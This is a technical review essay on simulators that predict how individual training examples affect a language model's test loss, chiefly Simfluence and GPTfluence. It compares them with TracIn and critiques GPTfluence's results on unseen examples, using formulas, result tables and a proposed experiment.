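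The practical version of TracIn replaces each measured change with a hypothetical one, estimated from gradients. Influence functions fit the same pattern, but their hypothetical change comes from starting at the final checkpoint and taking a single step of Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature. The resulting *B*ᵢ equals the influence-function estimate of the change in test loss.

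Guu and colleagues point out that one could fit both *A* and *B* to these hypothetical changes, which would let the team simulate runs that include its new examples. But the team would again have to compute gradients from the large model at several checkpoints for each new example, and Guu and colleagues give no results for this variant. Their other experiments suggest that hypothetical changes are a poor substitute for measured ones.

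### How many training steps the simulator needs

A straight line has two unknowns, so the team needs at least two steps on each training example. The test loss before each step must differ, or the regression could not separate the multiplicative effect from the additive one. For *n* examples this comes to 2*n* steps, which one run of two epochs provides at a batch size of 1. Larger batches also need roughly 2*n* steps, because there are still 2*n* parameters to learn.

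A line fitted to only two noisy measurements per example would be unreliable. Guu and colleagues say that 20*n* to 60*n* steps are more than sufficient in their experiments, but they appear to count each example in a batch as a separate step. Their fitting runs visit each training example about 51 times on the two smaller tasks and 20 times on the largest. With batches of four, that is only about 13*n* and 5*n* actual steps.

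Each test example needs its own simulator. With the team's 100,000 original examples and, say, 1,000 test examples, the simulators have 200 million learned numbers in total. These are easy to store, but measuring the losses takes a lot of computation. If the team records every test loss after every step, even the minimum of 200,000 steps requires 200 million forward passes. With 500 tokens per test example and an 8-billion-parameter model, these take about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 670 times as many as training once on the original data. The team could measure less often, but it would then need correspondingly more training. Guu and colleagues calculate that even the additive version takes more computation than TracIn once the test examples outnumber TracIn's checkpoints, if there are far more training examples than test examples.

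This kind of simulator therefore suits a team that tracks a small, fixed set of test items and retrains often anyway. Guu and colleagues note that pretraining large language models is an exception, because a single run can take months.

### Results on held-out runs

Guu and colleagues tested the simulator on three language tasks. In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In COPA, it chooses the more plausible of two continuations, and in Winogrande, it identifies what a pronoun refers to. On RTE and COPA, each run lasted four epochs and used 64 examples from a pool of 100. On Winogrande, each run lasted one and a half epochs and used 1,024 examples from a pool of 1,536.

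Each setting had 32 runs. The researchers fitted the simulator to 20 of them, used 2 to choose *λ*, and held out 10 for testing. The table gives average results on the held-out runs for T0, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The runs used IA3, a method that updates only a small part of the model.

| Predictor | COPA, all-steps error | COPA, final-step correlation | RTE, all-steps error | RTE, final-step correlation |
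|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, gradients at all steps | 5.792 | 0.469 | 3.733 | 0.034 |
| Simulator, additive part only | 2.506 | 0.786 | 3.096 | 0.543 |
| Simulator, multiplicative part only | 1.557 | 0.763 | 5.818 | 0.599 |
| Simulator with both parts | 1.503 | 0.886 | 0.819 | 0.887 |

TracIn's predictions had the wrong scale, so Guu and colleagues rescaled them by the factor that best fitted the true losses. This favored TracIn, because no one would know that factor in advance, but the simulator still did much better.

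The methods in the first two rows are both additive and differ mainly in whether they use gradient estimates or measured losses. On COPA, using measured losses accounts for most of the total reduction in error. On RTE, it reduces the error only slightly, and most of the reduction comes from combining the two parts. However, the RTE errors vary greatly between runs. The standard deviation was 14.311 for the multiplicative version and 1.222 for the full simulator, whose average error was smaller than its standard deviation. Errors that grow from step to step may explain some of this variation.

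The simulator did worse when training updated all of the model's parameters. Its final-step correlation for T0 was 0.628 on COPA and 0.813 on RTE. For another language model, T5-LMA, it was 0.565 on COPA, 0.399 on RTE and 0.383 on Winogrande. Guu and colleagues don't explain these differences. Winogrande had the fewest visits per training example, but RTE had as many with T5-LMA, where the correlation was low, as with IA3, where it was high, so a shortage of data can't be the whole reason. The error was lowest, at 0.175, for T5-LMA on COPA, even though the correlation there was middling. Errors from different settings are hard to compare because the losses vary by different amounts.

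The held-out runs contain new combinations of examples the simulator was fitted on. Two random draws of 64 from a pool of 100 share about 41 examples on average, and the chance that a given example appears in none of the 20 fitting runs is about one in a billion. The results therefore support using the simulator to compare curricula built from those examples, but they provide no evidence about new ones. Guu and colleagues also don't compare their simulator with a baseline that ignores the choice of training data, and such a baseline could score well on both measures.

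### The limits and a proposed remedy

Guu and colleagues list unseen examples as a limitation, and the formula shows what would happen if someone simulated a run with one. The record doesn't constrain the new example's *A* and *B*, so the penalty sets both to zero. At a batch size of 1, the predicted loss after training on any new example is then 0 × (previous loss) + 0 = 0, as if the example had taught the model the test item perfectly. In a batch of four, the missing *A* would make the loss appear to fall by about a quarter.

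To get real values, the team would have to train on each new example at least twice and record the test losses. With a batch size of 1, it could keep the numbers it already has for the old examples. But the team wanted the scores so it could decide whether to train on the new examples.

The simulator also can't represent the effect of examples that are useful only in combination. In Guu and colleagues' illustration, one example states that Paris is in France and a later one that France is in Europe. Together they may let the model learn that Paris is in Europe, though neither would be enough alone. The simulator's only record of earlier training is the current loss, so if the first example leaves the loss on the Paris question unchanged, the simulator has no trace of it when the second arrives. For the same reason, it treats any two helpful examples as partly redundant, even if they provide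 different information.

The simulator also does not account for the learning rate or the internal state of the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates. Each example keeps the same *A* and *B* throughout a run, although updates may be large at the start and tiny at the end. A team that changes its learning rate would need to record new runs.

For the problem of unseen examples, Guu and colleagues propose computing *A* and *B* from the examples themselves:

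*A*ᵢ = *Φ*(*z*ᵢ)·*Φ*(*t*) and *B*ᵢ = *Ψ*(*z*ᵢ)·*Ψ*(*t*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the training example, *t* is the test example, and *Φ* and *Ψ* are encoders, small networks that turn any example into a short list of numbers. The dot products replace the separately learned parameters, and *α* and *β* are still sums over the batch. A new example would need only a pass through the encoders, and one simulator could serve every test example. The encoders could also learn from fewer runs, since what they learn from one example applies to similar ones. Guu and colleagues left this design for future work, and Chai and colleagues later built a similar simulator.

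If the training and test examples are the same, *B*ᵢ in the formula as written is the dot product of a list with itself, which can't be negative. The additive part therefore can't lower the loss on an example when the model trains on that example. Separate encoders for training and test examples would remove this restriction.

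## A simulator that reads the text of the examples

GPTfluence, the simulator that Chai and colleagues built, works much like Simfluence, where the loss after a training step is *A* times the previous loss plus *B*. GPTfluence computes *A* and *B* from the text of a training example and a test example, so it can simulate the effect of training examples that don't appear in any recorded run.

### From text to a predicted loss

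The method has five steps:

1. Train the language model several times on different random subsets of the data. Log the batches and measure every test example after every step.
2. Run each training example *z* and each test example *t* through a pretrained sentence encoder. This gives two embeddings, *h*(*z*) and *h*(*t*), which are lists of 384 numbers in the main experiments. The encoder's own parameters never change.
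3. Multiply the two embeddings by learned matrices and take the dot product of the results to get *A*. A second pair of matrices gives *B*.
4. Add up the *A*s and the *B*s in the batch, and predict the next loss from the earlier ones.
5. Adjust the matrices so that the predictions match the logs.

In symbols, step 3 is:

*A*(*z*, *t*) = *W*ᵀ*h*(*z*) · *U*ᵀ*h*(*t*)

*B*(*z*, *t*) = *W*′ᵀ*h*(*z*) · *U*′ᵀ*h*(*t*)

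The prediction can use the last *n* losses instead of only the latest one. Write *L*ₛ for the loss on the test example after step *s*. Then:

*L*ₛ = *α*₁*L*ₛ₋₁ + *α*₂*L*ₛ₋₂ + … + *α*ₙ*L*ₛ₋ₙ + *β*

Each *α* has its own pair of matrices. It is the sum of the corresponding *A*s over the batch at step *s*. The constant *β* is the sum of the *B*s. Chai and colleagues set *n* to 1 in their main experiments.

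To find the matrices, they minimize this sum over the logged steps:

Σ (recorded value − predicted value)² + *λ* × (sum of the squares of all learned parameters)

This is Simfluence's objective, except that the learned parameters are the entries of the matrices. GPTfluence also simulates a new run the way Simfluence does.

Suppose one of the team's new examples has the projected vector (0.6, 0.3) for the multiplicative part and (0.1, −0.2) for the additive part. The test example has (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and its loss is 2.0. With a batch size of 1:

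*A* = 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9

*B* = 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.05

new loss = 0.9 × 2.0 − 0.05 = 1.75

The same two training vectors can be reused for any other test example. If a second test example has the vectors (0.8, 1.6) and (1, 0.5), then *A* is 0.96 and *B* is 0, so the new training example reduces the loss on that test example only from 2.0 to 1.92.

This calculation derives the new example's vectors from its text, using an encoder and matrices that all examples share, so it needs no parameters specific to that example. Simfluence would need 200 million learned parameters for the team's 100,000 old examples and 1,000 test examples, while GPTfluence has 11.4 million regardless of the number of examples.

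The equations also avoid a problem in Guu and colleagues' proposal, which used the same encoder on both sides and so could never give an example a negative *B* on itself. Chai and colleagues use one encoder too, but *W*′ and *U*′ can differ. (Their appendix calls the layers "weight-sharing" without specifying which weights the layers share. If *W*′ and *U*′ were the same, the problem would return.)

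### A learned similarity in place of the gradient

TracIn also scores a pair of examples with a dot product, but the vectors are gradients from the large model. GPTfluence uses projected embeddings instead, so a new example needs a pass through a small encoder rather than a forward and backward pass through the language model. It can also predict measures that have no useful gradient, such as the quality of a generated translation. GPTfluence is fit to measured losses, so its predictions have the right scale without the correction that Guu and colleagues had to apply to TracIn.

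The disadvantage is that an embedding contains no information about the language model. If the model has already learned what a training example teaches, the example's gradient is close to zero. GPTfluence doesn't take the loss on the training example as an input, so it assigns the example the same *A* and *B* before and after the model learns this. Apart from the test example's current loss, all its information about the model comes from past runs.

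A sentence encoder can also give nearly the same embedding to two texts that differ in one decisive word, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The learned matrices can magnify a small difference, but only if the recorded runs show that it matters. The encoder is also limited to 512 tokens, while most of the language models in the experiments accepted up to 2,048, so the end of a long example may have no effect on its score.

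### Batch size and learning rate

Like Simfluence, GPTfluence depends on the batch size, because *α* is a sum over the batch. If a simulator fitted to runs with batches of four simulated a run with batches of eight, *α* would be about 2 instead of 1, and the predicted loss would roughly double at every step. Averaging over the batch instead of summing would avoid this.

Like Simfluence, GPTfluence doesn't take the learning rate as an input. In Chai and colleagues' runs, the rate falls linearly from its peak to zero, so in a three-epoch run its average in the first epoch is five times its average in the last. The fitted values fall between the effects of early and late visits to an example, so they would probably overstate the effect of an example used only at the end of a run.

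An example's position in training matters in large runs as well. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measures a finished model's loss on each of its training batches, in their original order, and uses the curve to decide where to place data. The developers of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 included the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in the final phase of training, but the model's score on held-out GSM8K problems did not improve. According to the paper, predicted curves can explain this puzzling result.

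### The recorded runs

Chai and colleagues recorded 352 training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, in six sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tests cover five tasks:

- RTE, described earlier;
- SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative;
- BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage;
- WebNLG, which turns structured data into sentences;
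- WMT-16, which is translation between German and English.

In the fine-tuning experiments, each run trained the 410-million-parameter model on a single task, using 128 examples from a pool of 200. There were 32 runs for each of the five tasks, or 160 in all. The other 192 runs used instruction tuning, in which a model trains on several tasks at once with written instructions. Each used 768 examples, 128 from each of the five tasks and 128 from a summarization dataset. There were 32 of these runs for each model size.

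The researchers held out five runs from every 32 for testing. As in Guu and colleagues' experiments, these runs contain new combinations of examples already seen in training.

### Results on familiar examples

The table gives the results for instruction tuning at 410 million parameters. Each cell shows the all-steps error, then the final-step rank correlation. The TracIn results use gradients from every step.

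| Task | TracIn | Simfluence | GPTfluence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.757 / 0.460 | 1.477 / 0.426 | 0.220 / 0.644 |
| SST-2 | 0.446 / −0.089 | 1.133 / 0.696 | 0.111 / 0.834 |
| BoolQ | 0.782 / −0.066 | 1.189 / 0.793 | 0.132 / 0.828 |
| WebNLG | 0.050 / 0.836 | 0.036 / 0.986 | 0.002 / 0.994 |
| WMT-16 | 0.030 / 0.963 | 0.016 / 0.997 | 0.002 / 0.998 |
| Average | 0.413 / 0.421 | 0.770 / 0.779 | 0.093 / 0.860 |

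GPTfluence's average error is about an eighth of Simfluence's. At 1 billion parameters it is about a tenth, 0.055 compared with 0.537. The correlations are less informative, because the starting order of the test examples probably accounts for the high values on the last two tasks. On BoolQ, GPTfluence's lead of 0.035 is much smaller than the standard deviation across held-out runs, which was 0.154 for GPTfluence and 0.201 for Simfluence.

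The gap nearly disappears in fine-tuning, where the average error was 0.015 for GPTfluence and 0.026 for Simfluence. Simfluence was slightly better on RTE, with an error of 0.035 against 0.036.

Chai and colleagues suggest that fitting separate parameters for every example is inefficient, and that the richer, more varied data in instruction tuning exposes this. The number of measurements supports their explanation. In fine-tuning, Simfluence has 2,400 measurements (25 fitting runs of 96 steps) for the 400 numbers it has to learn about each test example, or six per number. In instruction tuning, it has 7,776 measurements (27 runs of 288 steps) for 2,400 numbers, or about three per number. The shortage affects GPTfluence less because it can combine the measurements from all test examples and tasks.

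Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers fitted the baseline. Simfluence's objective is a penalized regression with an exact solution, but they fitted it by gradient descent and stopped early in fine-tuning, and perhaps in instruction tuning too. They report that changing the settings made little difference.

These results can't show whether the text itself helps. Fine-tuning uses only 200 training texts, and each embedding has 384 numbers. If the embeddings are linearly independent, a linear projection can assign any value to each text for a given test example. GPTfluence could then fit the logs by treating each embedding as a label for its text, much as Simfluence uses an index, without learning anything that applies to new texts.

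Chai and colleagues also predicted two measures of generated text. BLEU scores a text from 0 to 100 by the short word sequences it shares with a reference, and ROUGE-L scores it from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words they have in common. In instruction tuning at 410 million parameters, the average squared error in predicting BLEU was 8.41 for GPTfluence and 27.81 for Simfluence, or typical errors of about 3 and 5 points. In fine-tuning, the errors were almost equal at 37.12 and 37.72, both typically about 6 points. GPTfluence predicted ROUGE-L more accurately in both settings.

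All of these tests compare predicted and actual results over a run. None checks the influence of a single example against retraining, and there is no LDS. The closest test is a search for wrong labels, in which Chai and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a subset of SST-2 and ranked the examples by the simulated multiplicative effect of each one on itself. GPTfluence found wrong labels at about the same rate as random inspection, and TracIn did slightly better. Yet after the researchers corrected the labels they found and retrained, GPTfluence's ranking gave the highest test accuracy, especially when they inspected only a small part of the data. They don't explain how a ranking that finds no more errors than chance can give better accuracy. The detection result is a reason to be cautious about using *A* as a score for individual examples, even if the simulated loss curves are accurate.

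### Changing the encoder, the memory and the measurements

Chai and colleagues varied three parts of the design, starting with the encoder. A small sentence encoder from the BERT family gave better simulations than encoders taken from Pythia, and larger Pythia encoders weren't consistently better than smaller ones. This is surprising, because Pythia is the model whose training the simulator has to predict. They suggest that BERT has an advantage because it uses the context on both sides of each word. But their BERT encoder, MiniLM, had also been trained to give similar sentences similar embeddings, and the experiment doesn't show whether that training or the two-sided context explains the better simulations.

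One past loss is a sensible default, because using more made little difference. On RTE, the final-step correlation rose from 0.746 with one past loss to 0.785 with ten, but the standard deviation between runs was about 0.09 and the all-steps error stayed at 0.036. On WebNLG, the correlation for BLEU fell from 0.80 to 0.74. A simulator that uses ten past losses also needs ten starting values, about a tenth of a 96-step run.

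The most useful result for the team is that it doesn't have to measure the test examples at every step. Chai and colleagues kept one measurement in every ten steps and used it for the steps in between, which they report cut data collection time by almost 90%. Accuracy fell, but the all-steps error was still comparable to Simfluence's and the final-step correlation was better.

But sparse measurement makes the influence of single examples harder to estimate, which these figures don't reflect. The altered log shows no change for nine steps and then ten steps' worth of change at once. With batches of eight, the simulator has little information about which of the 80 examples caused it. It could still predict the overall curve well while attributing the changes to the wrong examples.

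### Cost per prediction

Chai and colleagues measured how long each method takes per sample:

| Method | Seconds per sample | Operations per sample |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 153.0 | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| Simfluence | 0.1 | 16 |
| GPTfluence | 0.2 | 5.3 × 10⁶ |

GPTfluence is about 765 times as fast as TracIn. Its operation count must leave out the encoder, because MiniLM takes about 21 million operations to encode even one token. Leaving it out is reasonable for familiar examples, whose embeddings the team can store, but each new example has to go through the encoder once. Encoding the team's 10,000 new examples of 500 tokens each takes about 10¹⁴ operations, roughly 1/2,000 of the 2.4 × 10¹⁷ needed to compute one gradient per example in an 8-billion-parameter model.

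The table also excludes the training runs. In fine-tuning, the 27 runs for fitting and validation make 10,368 visits to training examples, or about 52 for each example in the pool of 200. Each visit takes as much computation as a gradient, so computing one gradient for each of those 200 examples would have taken much less computation. The simulator can save computation only if it is accurate on many examples outside the pool. Chai and colleagues list the computation required for the runs as a fundamental constraint, and it kept them from testing models with 13 billion parameters or more.

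### Later predictors of training

Several predictors from 2026 also learn from records of past training, but most describe the data by something other than the text of each example. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) adds the inputs that GPTfluence lacks. Its predictor takes a run's configuration, such as the learning rate, batch size and model size, and a point in training, and predicts the loss at that point. It doesn't feed one step's prediction into the next, so errors can't build up. It uses TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of numbers, which receives past runs as context and needs no further training.

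Li and Liu also compared their predictions with a control, a single loss curve that they shifted up or down for each run. The tests of GPTfluence had no control of this kind. On models larger than those in the records, TabPFN's error in predicting how the gaps between learning rates change over time was 38% lower than the control's. In another experiment, adding measurements from the first 20% of a run reduced the error on the rest by 56%, averaged over seven runs.

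In some of Li and Liu's experiments, the predictor identifies a mixture of training data only by name. Removing the name raised the error on larger models nearly eightfold, so the data clearly matter. But the predictor could learn nothing about a new mixture from its name, just as Simfluence can learn nothing about a new example from its identifier. When Li and Liu instead described a mixture by the proportions of its sources, the predictor could handle mixtures absent from the records. With five sources, its error was about 20–40% below that of the best of the fitted formulas, although the formulas were more accurate than the predictor with two.

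Two other methods make predictions for whole runs. *TuneAhead* (2026) predicts the result of fine-tuning from statistics of the dataset and signals from a short probe. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) uses language models to continue a loss curve, given its early part and a description of the architecture, optimizer and training budget. Either could help the team decide whether a run is worth finishing, but neither would score each of the 10,000 new examples.

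*STRIDE* (2026) estimates the influence of individual examples. It learns adjustments to a model's internal activations that imitate the effect of retraining on a subset, then calculates each example's contribution from the results for many subsets. Like a datamodel, it presumably has no score for an example that was in none of those subsets.

The methods most similar to GPTfluence predict forgetting, where new training makes a model worse at things it could already do. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) predicts whether training on one example will make a model fail on another. It takes the dot product of learned representations of the two texts and adds a constant for how often the second example is forgotten in general, so the dot product only has to capture what depends on the pair. The same change would suit GPTfluence, because its predictions can be accurate largely by reflecting how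 a test example usually behaves.

*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024) tests a predictor that is closer still. It has a frozen sentence encoder, two trainable layers and a dot product, but it averages over the training examples instead of summing. It predicts how much the loss on old texts will rise after fine-tuning on a new task. A simpler predictor, which adds one number for the task to one number for the old text and ignores the content of both, had equal or lower error in seven of eight comparisons across four models. With a 1-billion-parameter model and new kinds of tasks, the simpler predictor's error was 2.81, compared with 3.53 for the text-based one.

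The comparison favors the simpler predictor, because that predictor also used the measured forgetting of 30 old texts for every new task. Those measurements require at least a few steps of training on the task, so a team that wants scores before any training can't get them. Jin and Ren also found that fixed measures of similarity were almost useless. Forgetting's correlations with text similarity and with the dot product of gradients were both below 0.1 in absolute value. In a further test, combining the text-based predictor with measured forgetting gave better predictions.

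## Tests of the text-reading simulator on unseen examples

In Chai and colleagues' appendix, the error of GPTfluence's simulated losses rises about tenfold on one task and more than a hundredfold on the other when the training examples are new. These results support a much weaker claim than the "robust generalization capabilities to unseen training data" described in their abstract.

The tests cover only two of the five tasks, RTE (inference) and WebNLG (text generation). In fine-tuning, the new examples presumably come from the same task as the old ones. In instruction tuning, they differ in kind from the data used to build the simulator (they are "out of distribution"), but Chai and colleagues don't name the source datasets in the appendix. Each cell shows the all-steps error, then the final-step rank correlation. The first row gives the results on familiar examples. For instruction tuning,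 these results are for the 410-million-parameter model, which Chai and colleagues use by default for further analysis.

| What is new | RTE, fine-tuning | WebNLG, fine-tuning | RTE, instruction tuning | WebNLG, instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 / 0.746 | 0.011 / 0.985 | 0.220 / 0.644 | 0.002 / 0.994 |
| Training examples | 0.346 / 0.913 | 1.251 / 0.892 | 0.781 / −0.082 | 2.398 / 0.358 |
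| Test examples | 0.351 / −0.024 | 0.403 / 0.123 | 1.137 / −0.011 | 22.627 / 0.247 |
| Both | 0.984 / −0.048 | 0.886 / 0.190 | 1.110 / −0.047 | 2.708 / 0.072 |

The square roots of these squared errors give the typical error in a predicted loss. When fine-tuning uses new training examples, this error rises from about 0.2 to about 0.6 on RTE and from about 0.1 to about 1.1 on WebNLG.

Chai and colleagues conclude that GPTfluence generalizes better to new training examples than to new test examples, and that its performance is "mostly satisfactory". The correlations in fine-tuning support the first conclusion, but the errors don't. On RTE the errors with new training examples and with new test examples are almost equal, and on WebNLG the error is three times as large with new training examples. The case for generalization therefore depends on the final-step correlation. On RTE, strangely, that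 correlation rises from 0.746 to 0.913 when the training examples are new, although the predictions get much worse.

### Why the correlation rises on RTE

The most likely explanation is the order of the test examples by starting loss, which was also the explanation given earlier for the high correlations on translation. If the examples that start out hard are still hard after training, a simulator that predicted no change in any loss would also rank the final losses well.

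The invented numbers below, which are not results from the paper, show how the measure can behave this way. Predictor P estimates the losses closely but puts the first two in the wrong order. Predictor Q raises every starting loss by 20%.

| | Test example 1 | Test example 2 | Test example 3 | Squared error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting loss | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.50 | | |
| Actual final loss | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.25 | | |
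| Predictor P | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Predictor Q | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 0.227 | 1 |
| No change | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.064 | 1 |

Q's error is about 45 times P's, and its correlation is twice as high, which is a more extreme version of the RTE pattern. Yet Q predicts that training will raise the loss on all three test examples, when it lowers the loss on all three. Predicting no change in the losses would give the same perfect correlation with a smaller error.

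Comparing the changes in loss instead of the final losses reverses the ranking of P and Q. The actual changes are −0.20, −0.30 and −0.25. P predicts −0.12, −0.38 and −0.30, which are in the right order, so its rank correlation is 1. Q predicts +0.16, +0.20 and +0.30, which gives a rank correlation of −0.5.

GPTfluence could easily make errors like Q's. Suppose unfamiliar training examples make *α* 1% too high at every step. Ignoring the additive part, the predicted loss is 2.6 times what it should be by the end of a 96-step fine-tuning run. If the error is about the same for every test example, the order of the test examples doesn't change. There is some reason to expect a shared error. With batches of four, *A* has to be close to 0.25 for nearly every pair of examples, because the loss changes only slightly at each step. The simulator's vectors for familiar test examples must therefore have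 much in common, so an error in a new training example's vector will tend to shift all their predictions in the same direction.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* reports a similar effect in a simulation of forecasters with known accuracy. An error that affected a whole group of related runs made the forecasts less accurate but left the order of the runs unchanged.

This explanation accounts for a high correlation, but for the correlation to rise, the simulator must also misorder some test examples when the training data are familiar, as P does, and do so less when they are new. That is plausible because the simulator has fitted the familiar pairs individually. But the two RTE figures may also come from runs with different test examples, and losses that are further apart are easier to rank. If the starting order is the main cause, a prediction of no change should score around 0.9 on the runs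 with new training examples. On comparable runs with familiar data, that prediction would then beat GPTfluence's 0.746.

The gradient methods provide some indirect evidence. For RTE in instruction tuning at 410 million parameters, Chai and colleagues report an all-steps error of 1.156 for TracIn with ten checkpoints, 0.757 for TracIn with all checkpoints, and 12.061 for Grad-Dot, which takes the dot product of the gradients only in the final model. The methods' final-step correlations are 0.460, 0.460 and 0.459. They predict losses of very different sizes, so their nearly equal correlations probably come from something they share, and the starting losses are the obvious candidate.

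The collapse with new test examples is harder to excuse, because the simulator still receives their true starting losses and could preserve any useful starting order by predicting no change. Its correlation on RTE is nevertheless about zero. The simulator gives each unfamiliar test example a slope with a different error, and these differences change the order of the predicted losses. If two test examples start at the same loss and their slopes are 1% too high and 1% too low, their predicted losses differ almost sevenfold after 96 steps. If the starting order on RTE is as informative as the 0.913 suggests, GPTfluence does worse on new test examples than a predictor that ignores training.

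### Out-of-distribution data and generated text

In instruction tuning, the simulator's ranking becomes much less accurate even when only the training examples are new. The correlation falls from 0.644 to −0.082 on RTE and from 0.994 to 0.358 on WebNLG. The error on WebNLG is about 1,200 times as large as on familiar examples.

On familiar WebNLG examples, TracIn had an all-steps error of 0.050 and a correlation of 0.836, compared with 2.398 and 0.358 for GPTfluence on the new kind of training data. These results come from different runs, and unusual training data could move the test losses further. But the peak learning rate in these runs was only 2 × 10⁻⁷, so it would be surprising if the losses moved far enough to explain an error 48 times as large. Predicting no change in the losses would probably have been more accurate than GPTfluence on the new kind of data.

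Errors in the slope do more damage in longer runs because they compound. Instruction tuning takes 288 steps, over which an *α* that is 1% too high inflates the loss nearly 18-fold. The result for WebNLG with a new kind of test example seems to show this compounding. The average absolute error was 1.530, but the average squared error was 22.627 with a standard deviation of 203.637, so a small number of predictions must have been very wrong.

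GPTfluence can also simulate BLEU and ROUGE-L, two measures of generated text, and its results on new training examples are better for these measures. In fine-tuning on WebNLG, the squared error for ROUGE-L rose only from 0.007 to 0.008, and the correlation fell from 0.765 to 0.578. For BLEU, the typical error rose from about 7 points to 10, and the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.51.

These may be the most encouraging figures in the appendix, but they have the same weakness, since the simulator starts from the true initial score and some sentences are easier to generate than others. When the test examples are new, the ROUGE-L error stays almost as low, at 0.009, but the correlation drops to 0.288. The simulator can evidently achieve a low error on this measure without ranking the test examples well.

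The ROUGE-L predictions also fail when the training data is out-of-distribution. Their average absolute error is 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the BLEU predictions have an average absolute error of 10.8 points.

### The search for wrong labels

A simulator might predict whole loss curves badly and still pick out harmful examples. The mislabelled-data test described earlier, in which Chai and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, tests this more directly. Ranking the examples by their simulated effect on themselves found wrong labels about as often as random selection, but led to the highest accuracy after correction and retraining.

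The idea behind such a ranking is that a wrong label contradicts the rest of the data, so the model learns it mainly from the mislabelled example itself. Zhu and Cangelosi illustrate the gradient version on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by using each image's influence on itself to retrieve mislabelled images.

If a ranking is about as good as random selection at finding errors, it contains almost no information about which labels are wrong. If 400 of 1,000 examples were mislabelled, checking 200 at random would find about 80 of the errors and leave 320. In their conference slides, Chai and colleagues describe the result as "higher detection efficiency", which doesn't match the paper's comparison with random selection.

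The poor detection could be due to the encoder's weakness on texts that differ in one decisive word, since flipping a label changes only one word. If so, the simulator would also assign nearly the same influence to a new example whether its label was right or wrong. That would be a serious problem for a team deciding which of 10,000 new examples to buy.

The higher accuracy could mean that GPTfluence finds the most harmful wrong labels, even though it finds no more wrong labels than chance. It could also be luck, since accuracy varies between retraining runs. To find out, one could correct the same number of randomly chosen wrong labels, retrain with many seeds, and compare the average accuracies. Until someone does this, the result is weak evidence that GPTfluence can score individual examples.

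### Comparisons the tests leave out

The most obvious omission is a baseline that predicts no change. Chai and colleagues have released the logs of their training runs, so anyone can calculate it for the familiar examples from the first recorded loss on each test example. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, which forecasts the rest of a run from its early part, builds such a baseline into its main measure:

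skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of repeating the last observed value)

A score of zero means the forecast is no better than repeating the last value, and a negative score means it is worse. The test is demanding, and on noisy reward curves from reinforcement learning, the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored only 0.13. One large language model scored 0.65 on fine-tuning losses but −0.15 on rewards.

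The same benchmark shows how much a learned predictor can gain from familiar data. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* retrained a predictor on past runs. The predictor's skill fell from 0.79 to 0.28 when its training data excluded other runs from the same sweep (a set of runs that differ only in chosen settings). A skill of 0.28 is still clearly better than predicting no change, but this predictor doesn't estimate the influence of individual examples. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for GPTfluence on unseen examples.

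When the test examples are familiar, a second baseline is each example's average loss curve over the recorded runs. This baseline does not use the training data but could still be accurate. In their study of forgetting, Jin and Ren approximated the effect of each new task on each old text by multiplying one number for the task by one number for the text, which implies that the same texts are forgotten most whichever task the model learns. This approximation explained more than half of the variation for the OLMo language models.

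The tests on unseen data also have no gradient baseline, although TracIn, unlike Simfluence, can be run on new examples. TracIn doesn't learn from past examples, so there is no obvious reason for it to be less accurate on new ones. On familiar RTE examples in instruction tuning, its error was 0.757, slightly below GPTfluence's 0.781 on out-of-distribution training data. If TracIn is equally accurate on new examples, GPTfluence's only advantage there is speed.

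As with familiar examples, there is no LDS or other test across training sets. The team can't tell from the two measures from Guu and colleagues whether training on one set of new examples will lead to a lower test loss than training on another.

Chai and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only part of FLAN, a collection of instruction datasets, and say that the field needs recorded runs on more tasks and languages. They leave open whether the method works for other model architectures or for images, and they would like simulators that need fewer recorded runs. They don't list the loss of accuracy on unseen examples as a limitation.

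### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would hold the test examples fixed and vary the new training data. It could use the same model and settings as the RTE fine-tuning runs:

1. Take 400 training examples, remove near-duplicates and replace them with other examples, then divide the 400 into two pools of 200.
2. Fit GPTfluence to runs that use only the first pool.
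3. Draw 100 random subsets of 128 examples from the second pool. Train the model on each subset with five different random orderings, always from the same starting checkpoint.
4. Simulate all 500 runs. For each subset, average the predicted final losses over the five orderings, and do the same for the actual ones.
5. For each test example, calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual averages across the 100 subsets. Then average over test examples.

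Every run starts with the same loss on a given test example, so a predictor that assumes no change gives the same answer for all 100 subsets and can't rank them. Using the average loss curve as the prediction has the same problem. Any reliable positive correlation therefore has to come from information about the new training data.

The design resembles the LDS test of Sun and colleagues, who also train on 100 random subsets for each evaluation dataset. However, GPTfluence simulates whole runs, so its direct predictions should be the main result. An LDS would be a useful addition but can't replace them, since *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* points out that predictors can assign identical scores to individual examples and still disagree about whole sets of data.

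A positive correlation could still come from label counts alone. RTE has only two answers, and a subset with more "yes" answers may lower the loss on every test example whose answer is "yes". A predictor that only counts the labels in each subset would capture this effect, so it can serve as the first control. A second control could give each new example the fitted values of the most similar old one, which would show whether GPTfluence does more than copy from near neighbors. TracIn should also score the same subsets. If GPTfluence beats the first two controls, it has learned something useful about new training data. If it also performs nearly as well as TracIn, its speed makes it attractive for large pools.

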